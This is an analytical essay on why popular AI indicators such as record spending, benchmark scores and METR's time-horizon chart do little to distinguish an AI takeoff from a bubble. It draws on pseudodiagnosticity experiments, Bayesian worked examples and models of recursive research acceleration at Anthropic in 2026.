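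Measuring how much AI speeds up work takes a lot of effort, because it requires finding out how long the same work takes without AI. Asking people is easier but unreliable. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a 2026 profile of METR in The Star that first appeared in the New York Times, reports that software developers in METR's 2025 trial estimated that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. METR later estimated that the effect had probably changed to a speed-up of about 20 percent, so a journalist who wanted a current figure every quarter would need a new trial each time.

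### Who gains from publicity

Almost everyone who publicises these numbers has something to gain from them.

| Who | Number they publicise | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Benchmark records, funding rounds | Customers, recruits and better terms from investors |
| Chip makers | Their customers' capital expenditure | Confidence in their own future sales |
| Investors | Valuations | A higher price for shares they already own |
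| Benchmark authors | Scores on their own test | Attention, and sometimes business |
| Critics | The same records, as signs of excess | Readers, or profits if they have bet on a fall |

Some of these interests are publicly documented. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, and the start-ups behind the GDPx benchmark sell training data to AI companies. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, including the Audacious Project. It accepts free computing credits from the major AI companies, but no money. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, which both companies deny.

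Companies' motives for promoting these indicators are harder to document. OpenAI highlighted the better of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, perhaps because a higher score helps sell the model, or perhaps because its engineers thought a test with OpenAI's own features showed customers what they would get. The Star reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars in hopes of keeping METR's chart rising. The competition over scores is plausible, but no executive in the article gives the chart as a reason for spending. Pichai and Jassy justified their companies' spending by citing the risk of underinvesting and the size of the opportunity.

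The clearest statement of purpose comes from Fedus and colleagues, who wrote that they had set out to maximise parameter counts, but for a technical reason. Internal emails or testimony might show that some company inflated a number for publicity. Without such evidence, the table shows who benefits but not why they acted.

The table also helps explain why the numbers circulate so widely. A chip maker and an investor betting on a crash both have reason to publicize record capital expenditure, the first as proof of demand and the second as proof of unwise spending.

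### Studies of AI news

There seems to be no adequate study of how often journalists report these four indicators compared with others, such as adoption or reliability. The idea that the four dominate is therefore an impression.

Researchers have studied AI news extensively, but they have focused on questions other than why these indicators dominate discussion. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that most of these studies map the themes or sentiment of coverage. Most of the research reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) does the same, including an analysis of 30 years of the New York Times. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports a cautionary bias in North American news stories.

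Other studies measure the amount of news coverage. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that the share of Wall Street Journal articles related to AI risks rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. This shows growing attention to AI risks, but not which indicators the articles cite, since an article might contain a valuation, a benchmark score or no number at all.

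*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) comes closer to what a proper count would need. Its researchers extracted nearly 37,000 impacts of AI from 12,385 articles on 105 news sites in six countries. However, they selected articles about risks, so a routine report on Alphabet's earnings would probably not qualify, and almost two thirds of the articles are American. A proper count would have to start from all AI coverage, record every figure in it, and note whether the article mentions what the figure would look like if a rival explanation were true.

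### METR's chart in the press

METR's time horizon is a technical measurement that has become popular outside the AI community. METR has about 30 staff, but according to The Star, both AI researchers and Wall Street investors now study its chart for signs that the boom is fading or accelerating, or for confirmation of what they already believed. Some people claim that the chart is holding up the global stock market, which the reporter considers only a slight exaggeration. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, said METR's evaluations had "escaped containment" from the Silicon Valley AI community.

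METR's time-horizon chart is easy to retell because it has one rising line and a doubling time, like Moore's law. Its conditions are harder to include in a retelling. The profile describes the time horizon as the length of task that an agent can complete "reliably", but METR's best-known figure is for tasks on which a model fails half the time. The profile also says the measure shows how long an agent can work before getting stuck, but the hours on the chart are how long a human expert would need for the same task. The first slip makes agents sound more dependable than the measurement shows, and the second makes them sound more persistent.

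They appear in an otherwise careful article. It explains that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace. It also quotes a critic, Nathan Witkin, who thinks severe problems with the method make the evaluation almost useless.

People with opposite expectations have found support in METR's work. Optimists cite METR's chart as a sign that human-level AI is close, and people worried about safety cite it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. Sceptics prefer METR's trial, in which developers were slower when they used AI tools.

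The reporter asked METR's researchers how likely an intelligence explosion, the most extreme form of takeoff, was to start in 2026. Their answers ranged from less than 1 percent to around 10 percent, so the chart alone cannot have settled the question even for people who know its limits better than almost anyone.

### The pot from two islands

Psychologists have studied a mistake that could help explain such readings. In 1979 Michael Doherty, Clifford Mynatt, Ryan Tweney and Michael Schiavo asked people to imagine finding an old pot on the seabed. The pot came from one of two islands and had two known features, such as a curved handle and smooth clay. Four percentages showed how common each feature was on each island, and participants could look up two of them.

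Looking up the same feature on both islands was the useful choice, because the comparison gives a likelihood ratio. The overwhelming majority chose other pairs, often two features on the same island, and then drew conclusions from them. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity, the tendency to choose evidence that seems to help decide between two hypotheses but does not.

The team reported exact percentages for a later version of the task. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, gave four such problems to 167 psychology students. In the first, the pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and the two islands were equally likely at the start. Stickers hid these figures:

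| Share of pots with the feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61 percent | 66 percent |
| Curved handle | 52 percent | 58 percent |

A student who uncovered both Coral Island figures would learn that most of the island's pots had wide mouths and most had curved handles. Coral Island would then seem a good match, although both features are more common on Shell Island. Even the right comparison, between the two islands' figures for wide mouths, gives a likelihood ratio of only 66 ÷ 61, or 1.08, which raises the probability of Shell Island from 50 percent to 52 percent.

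Only 20 percent of the 87 students in the control group chose a useful pair on the first problem. Two of the six possible pairs were useful, so students who peeled stickers at random would have succeeded a third of the time. The researchers told the students which island was correct after each problem, but only 33 percent chose a useful pair on the fourth.

Students often learned the wrong lesson from the feedback. On the third problem, 41 students in the control group chose a useless pair but still named the correct island, and all 41 chose a useless pair again on the fourth.

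The other 80 students had to uncover a third sticker after learning the answer, so they always saw one feature compared across both islands. Their success rate rose from 26 percent to 71 percent. Getting the answer wrong and then seeing a comparison seems to have mattered most. Of the students who chose an unhelpful pair and got the first problem wrong, 22 out of 39 switched to a useful pair on the second, compared with 9 out of 44 in the control group.

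People who follow AI rarely get that combination. Those who expect takeoff and those who expect a bubble both correctly predict another benchmark record. Like the 41 students, both groups receive confirmation that their method works.

### Objections to the experiments

The mistake extends beyond psychology students, but it depends on how people receive the information. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes an earlier experiment with 65 advanced medical students. The students learned that 84 percent of patients with disease A had a rash, and could ask for one more figure before choosing between diseases A and B. Only 11 students asked in both of their problems how common the rash was with disease B.

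In a different experiment, participants had to work out whether an invisible creature was a "Glom" or a "Fizo". They could see that 10 percent of Gloms and 50 percent of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 28 percent of Gloms and 32 percent of Fizos ate iron ore. Most preferred questions like the one about hula hoops, which better distinguish the two creatures. Doherty and his colleagues concluded that people choose well when they can see both percentages, but badly when they have to think to ask for the second. Participants showed the same pattern when choosing information to convince someone else, so an advocate who cites a weak indicator may sincerely believe it is strong.

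A more fundamental objection is that the supposed mistake may not be a mistake. In *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) analysed a problem about a car that is either model X or model Y, does more than 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical trouble. Participants knew that 65 percent of X cars reach that mileage, and could ask for one more percentage. In the original experiment, 59 percent asked how many X cars avoid mechanical trouble instead of how many Y cars reach the mileage.

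Crupi and colleagues assumed that someone who knows nothing about a missing percentage should treat every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely, for an average of 50. The probability of model X is then already 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.50), or 57 percent, before any further question. They calculated how much each possible question would raise the chance of being right. Asking about the reliability of X cars raises it by 8.4 percentage points, to 65 percent. Asking about the mileage of Y cars, which was supposed to be the only rational choice, raises it by 5.3 points, to 62 percent.

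Bad news about the favourite can change the answer a lot. If only 10 percent of X cars were reliable, model Y would become much more likely, whereas if 90 percent of Y cars reached the mileage, Y would become only slightly more likely than X. The analysis also predicts that people should compare the two models when the first percentage is low, and most participants did so when the experimenters lowered it from 65 to 35.

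Others have defended the original interpretation, but further experiments suggest that presentation matters a great deal. Bond, Ormerod and Ball (2013), in *Pseudodiagnosticity misdiagnosed?*, tested 150 people online. In the simplest problems, participants' choices differed clearly from an even spread when the known percentage concerned the first option listed, but not when it concerned the second. This dependence on the layout of a table is evidence against a deep-seated flaw in reasoning.

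The information people choose depends on the purpose of the question too. Tsiourpas, Vallée-Tourangeau and Kordoutis (2010), in *Determinants of diagnostic and pseudodiagnostic information selection*, gave 200 students one of four versions of the car problem. In the two versions that asked them to identify a sister's car, 44 percent and 28 percent chose a useful pair of figures. In the two that asked them to decide which car to buy or build, 66 percent did. But a buyer wants good mileage for its own sake, so comparing two cars on mileage requires no understanding of evidence.

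### One record, two conclusions

The analysis by Crupi and his co-authors shows that it is reasonable to ignore the alternative hypothesis when, like their participants, people know nothing about the missing percentages. People who follow AI don't meet this condition. They know that companies also set spending records in a bubble, so they have no good reason to put the missing probability at 50 percent.

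Suppose an optimist and a sceptic both start with even odds between takeoff and a bubble. As in the earlier example, record capital expenditure has a probability of 0.98 under takeoff and 0.80 in a bubble. The optimist thinks only about takeoff and treats the probability in a bubble as unknown, at 0.50, while the sceptic does the reverse.

| | Probability of record under takeoff | Probability of record in a bubble | Conclusion after one record |
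|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.98 | 0.50 (assumed) | Takeoff 66 percent |
| Sceptic | 0.50 (assumed) | 0.80 | Bubble 62 percent |
| Someone who compares | 0.98 | 0.80 | Takeoff 55 percent |

Two people who started out in agreement have moved in opposite directions after seeing the same record quarter. If they treated four such quarters as separate pieces of evidence, the optimist would reach 94 percent for takeoff and the sceptic 87 percent for a bubble. Both reported the numbers accurately and applied Bayes' rule correctly, but each guessed the value in one cell of the table.

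No experiment has shown that investors or AI researchers reason this way, and they may disagree mainly because they started from different priors. But the students improved when someone showed them the comparison, so a news report on record spending could help readers by adding a sentence on how spending behaved in the telecoms boom before the crash.

### The case for the popular numbers

An indicator that does little to distinguish between today's scenarios may have been more useful in the past. Someone who thought in 2023 that language models had peaked with GPT-4 would have expected METR's time horizon to level off. Instead, GPT-5's time horizon was about 50 times as long as GPT-4's, even allowing for METR's later correction. METR did not design its measure to produce an exponential curve, and its co-founder Beth Barnes told the New York Times that the team had not expected "such a clear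 trend".

The popular numbers are also useful to people who have to act whichever scenario is true, such as grid operators and investors in chip makers. Parameter counts matter to regulators because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the formula for training compute, a model with 100 billion active parameters exceeds that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A regulator who knows the parameter and token counts can apply the rule without judging how intelligent the model is.

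Most of these numbers are also hard to fake. Auditors check a listed company's annual accounts, and much of what it spends on chips appears as revenue in its suppliers' accounts. Outsiders can rerun many benchmarks on a released model. Parameter counts of closed models are the exception, as the rumours about GPT-6 showed. By contrast, an internal estimate of how much AI speeds up research may rest on a survey that outsiders cannot repeat.

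But reliability can only partly make up for low diagnostic value. The contrasting sign in the earlier example had a probability of 0.60 under takeoff and 0.05 in a bubble, a likelihood ratio of 12. Suppose a company always announces the sign when it occurs, but also announces it 30 percent of the time when it hasn't. The probability of an announcement is then 0.72 under takeoff and about 0.34 in a bubble. The ratio drops to about 2.1, still well above the 1.2 for record capital expenditure. The company would have to announce the sign about 70 percent of the time when it hadn't occurred before audited figures showing record spending were equally good evidence.

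## When a popular indicator becomes diagnostic

Observers learn little when a popular indicator rises as it would under every scenario. They can learn much more when it fails to rise, when its expected rate of increase differs between scenarios, or when a second number shows how large it is in relative terms. It also helps if people with different expectations have recorded their predictions, and if several indicators do not all reflect the same cause.

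### A missing record

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies tests of a hypothesis by how much a pass should count for it and how much a failure should count against it.

| Test | If the hypothesis passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | Slight support | Strong evidence against it |
| Smoking-gun test | Strong support | Slight evidence against it |
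| Doubly decisive test | Strong support | Strong evidence against it |
| Straw in the wind | Slight support | Slight evidence against it |

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain viable. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city on the day of the crime. Evidence that she was abroad clears her, but evidence that she was in the city proves little, since many other people were there too.

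Record capital expenditure is a hoop test for takeoff. In the earlier example, the probability of a new record in a quarter was 0.80 in a bubble, 0.90 under steady progress and 0.98 in a takeoff, so the probability of no record was 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02. If the scenarios start out equally likely, dividing each of these by their sum, 0.32, gives the probability of each scenario after a quarter without a record: about 0.63 for a bubble, 0.31 for steady progress and 0.06 for a takeoff. A missing record is ten times as likely in a bubble as in a takeoff, but a record is only 1.2 times as likely in a takeoff as in a bubble.

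But a missing record should be rare. Its overall probability is the average of the three figures, about 11 percent. An analyst can work out in advance how much the quarterly figure should teach on average by using entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that the Forecasting Research Institute used for its cruxes. For several scenarios, it is:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the probability of a scenario, and the sum runs over all scenarios. Three equally likely scenarios have an entropy of 1.585 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

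| Result | Chance | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.893 | 1.580 |
| No record | 0.107 | 1.198 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 1.539 |

Watching for a record therefore removes about 0.05 bits of uncertainty on average, or 3 percent of the total. The contrasting sign from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, would remove 0.24 bits, about five times as much.

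The hoop test also depends heavily on the probability of record spending during a takeoff, which nobody knows precisely. If that probability were 0.90 instead of 0.98, a record would raise the probability of takeoff to 35 percent instead of 37, which hardly matters, but a missing record would leave it at 25 percent instead of 6. Shortages of chips or electricity could easily interrupt spending during a takeoff, so an analyst has to find out why there was no record before treating its absence as strong evidence.

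*Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) explains that how much a test shows also depends on whether the rival hypotheses exclude each other. The scenarios here exclude each other only because every future with a sharp fall in valuations counts as a bubble. Some of the 63 percent for a bubble could therefore belong to futures in which AI companies crash but AI later starts to improve itself.

### Rates and thresholds

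Scenarios may imply the same direction of change in an indicator but different amounts. Almost everyone expects scores on a broad capability index to rise over the next year, so a rise alone is weak evidence. The table gives invented probabilities for how fast the index will grow over that year compared with the past year.

| Growth compared with the past year | Bubble | Steady progress | Takeoff |
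|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.8 times as fast | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 to 1.3 times as fast | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| More than 1.3 times as fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Starting from equal odds, growth in the top row would raise the probability of a bubble to 70 percent, and growth in the bottom row would raise the probability of takeoff to 70 percent. Learning which row the growth was in would remove 0.27 bits of uncertainty on average, about six times as much as learning whether spending set a record.

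A faster rate can still have an ordinary cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several growth curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models.

The growth rate of a total can also rise because its fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue goes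 from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. Combined growth rises from 3.6 times a year to 4.8 and then 6.7, although neither company has accelerated.

### Totals and shares

A total can grow simply because everything around it is growing. Dividing it by a second quantity removes that part of the growth. The ratio of capital expenditure to AI revenue, for example, is useful for judging whether there is a bubble. For judging takeoff, a better ratio is the share of a company's research computing that runs its own AI agents.

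OpenAI has published the growth of this ratio but not the ratio itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. It could have risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, which would leave the agents a minor use of research computing, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent, which would mean that about half of research computing had shifted to them. OpenAI would have to publish the share itself to show which happened.

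### Predictions written beforehand

After an event, people can easily persuade themselves that their view implied it. A written prediction prevents this, but is most useful when every scenario includes a prediction for the same quantity and date. The grading of *AI 2027* did not meet this condition, because only one scenario had numbers.

The speed-up of AI research in 2026 comes closer to a fair test of competing forecasts. *AI 2027* projected a speed-up of 1.9 times by the end of the year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times, as thezvi notes, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, much closer to the *AI 2027* figure.

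The comparison is still imperfect. METR's plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so its low end equals the top of Greenblatt's forecast. The two forecasts concerned the effect of AI on research, while the measured doubling also has other causes. Greenblatt's forecast also doesn't represent the steady-progress scenario, which has no agreed number.

### Four signs, one cause

Record funding, spending, model sizes and benchmark scores often arrive together, but they count as four separate reasons to expect a takeoff only if they are independent within each scenario. Suppose each has a probability of 0.98 in a takeoff and 0.80 in a bubble, a ratio of 1.225. If the four are independent, their ratios multiply to 1.225⁴, or 2.25, which turns even odds into a 69 percent chance of takeoff. If one cause drives all four, the combined ratio stays near 1.225 and the chance is about 55 percent.

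A single flow of money can easily raise all four indicators. A funding round pays for computing power, and cloud companies build data centres to supply it, which raises their capital expenditure. The developer uses the new capacity to train larger models on more text, which tends to raise benchmark scores. Better scores attract customers and investors, who pay for the next round. Cunningham and colleagues include such a loop in their model and note that outside investment, rather than revenue, finances most of the developers' spending.

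An analyst can avoid double counting by estimating how likely each sign is given the signs already seen. For example, if spending has already hit a record, a benchmark record might have a probability of 0.97 in a bubble and 0.99 in a takeoff. The benchmark record's likelihood ratio would then be only 1.02 in favor of a takeoff.

A break in the loop would be more informative. If funding and capital expenditure fell while scores on a fixed scale kept accelerating, more money could not explain the improvement. That would be good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, even though the fall in valuations would count as a bubble under the definitions used here.

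### Measuring research uplift

Even under all five conditions, the popular indicators measure the mechanism that defines a takeoff only indirectly. AI research uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research, measures it more directly. An uplift of 2 means that researchers finish in six months what would take them a year without the tools.

Nobody has measured it well, but several figures bear on it.

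| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 4 times | Self-reported and probably too high |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | Coding is only part of research |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 times | Informal polls and interviews |
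| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Covers tasks that are easy to check |

METR's (2026) survey asked how much more value people produced because they had AI tools. Value and speed can differ, since a researcher may use an agent for extra analyses that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge their own speed-up badly.

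The amount of code is easier to count. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) argues that if each line is as useful and concise as before, eight times as much merged code implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. His colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions, and his mathematics was checked by an AI model but not by a second person.

The estimated uplift depends heavily on the assumptions, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If research output is the square root of the product of coding and everything else, then eight times as much code, with nothing else changed, gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8 times as much research. If the agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold and the uplift falls to 2. If coding also matters less than other work, the uplift falls below 2.

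The last two rows of the table could both be right, even though one has staff feeling 12 times as productive and the other shows only 1.9 times the progress. The staff may be overestimating, but Amdahl's law could also explain the gap. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, making the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12)).

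Such waiting could hold back further gains, but METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders cannot check this.

### Anthropic from September to November 2026

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 and more than doubled the best score on ARC-AGI-3. Yet Anthropic, whose models were competing for the lead, had found no sustained doubling in its own pace of progress attributable to AI. It judged in July that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for such an acceleration, and reached the same conclusion about its models in its August risk report. In its September document on Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

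By November the assessment had changed. METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

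These figures do not clearly show that AI has doubled the speed of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone made it about 1.7 times as fast. At the top of METR's range, where progress is three times as fast, the same calculation gives 2.6.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. According to a document dated the previous day, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is a forecast about the company's research and the second concerns a single model. Someone who already expects a takeoff should therefore not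 count the announcement as a new observation of one.

September's benchmark records would have looked the same whichever of these assessments was correct. METR's report was much more informative about whether AI was accelerating AI research, even though most of the best evidence was missing.

### Feedback loops

A takeoff requires more than a single doubling. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it multiplies three quantities:

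return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast companies add research staff and computing power. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set the return at 1. The last quantity measures how much more capable a model becomes when better algorithms make its training more efficient. The researchers estimate it at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition holds if the middle quantity exceeds 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the Epoch index must make research about 15 percent more productive.

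Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's staff later reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that figure is right, a fourfold speed-up over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, compounded. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.6, which is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

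This is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. Newer figures fit that view. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold of 15 percent a point, productivity doubles with a rise of about four and a half points on the index. If the internal model scored fewer than four and a half points above Mythos 5, the reports would imply an effect above the threshold. But the figures are staff members' own estimates, collected in informal polls, and individual productivity may rise much faster than that of a whole research programme.

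Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting takeoff either. AI may be able to improve only some of the processes that training relies on, and the others would then eventually limit the gain. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and a year of doubled progress could be one.

AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. The feedback loop of AI improving AI requires only the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, so sales, wages and productivity in the rest of the economy could look much as they would under steady progress.

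### Capability and efficiency

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) addresses a similar question by dividing AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and computing power fixed.

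Progress in only one of the two eventually stalls. If efficiency improves but capability does not, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then waits for humans to do the rest. If capability improves but efficiency does not, AI takes over more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across all of them. Ideas also become harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research than the last. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these returns to exceed 1:

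efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability return = shrinkage of the human-only share of tasks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

Tadepalli sets σ, the ease of substituting one research task for another, at 0.61. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio, the efficiency return, is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

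Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. He estimates how research work is spread across task lengths from how long METR's tasks take humans. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still requires humans. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. The software part alone gives a capability return of about 3.5, far above the threshold.

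All of these inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from ranges that cover the published estimates.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so acceleration sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of a takeoff, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier of the two to hold AI back, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of simulations.

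Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration sustains itself, while learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24 percent. The remaining 31 percent depends on how the inputs combine. A self-sustaining acceleration never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 percent of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

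This helps explain why another benchmark record is weak evidence. Records on harder tasks mostly show that capability is improving, and it improved fast enough in 85 percent of simulations anyway. The cost of reaching a fixed score is more relevant because it shows efficiency. One estimate, based on the prices of open-weight models on a fixed science test, is that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only training improvements that work equally well for small and large models, is about 9 percent a year. Better measurements of the leading companies' models could considerably narrow the gap between these estimates.

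The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which could hold back research even if AI did all the thinking. It also omits the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing what to investigate, which could produce an acceleration that the model doesn't predict. Tadepalli's result is less pessimistic than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, partly because he infers AI's contribution from time horizons instead of staff surveys. Both papers came out before METR's November findings.

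### Late signals and distorted measures

Measures of AI's contribution to research are closer to the mechanism than the popular indicators are, but outsiders often see them late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If time horizons double every four months, those of the company's internal models could have nearly doubled in the almost four months before the public learned of the possible warning.

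Detecting a trend adds another delay, because a change in the rate of progress becomes clear only after several new models. Some of these models may be unreleased, as some were at Anthropic.

Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. METR cautions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence about a takeoff could make a takeoff more likely.

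A measure can also become less accurate once people have a reason to influence it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Engineers rewarded for the amount of code they merge can let their agents write longer programs. Anthropic has a reason to give a low estimate of its own acceleration, because it plans stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring once it reaches its acceleration threshold. It also has a reason to give a high estimate, to appeal to investors hoping for self-improving AI.

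Regulators would face the same problem if they used these measures as limits. Tadepalli suggests that a government could cap efficiency progress to prevent a runaway acceleration. In his model, cutting the baseline efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough. Developers would then have a reason to test efficiency on tasks where their costs had fallen least. A regulator could make this harder by choosing the tasks itself, keeping them secret and measuring computing power directly instead of relying on prices.
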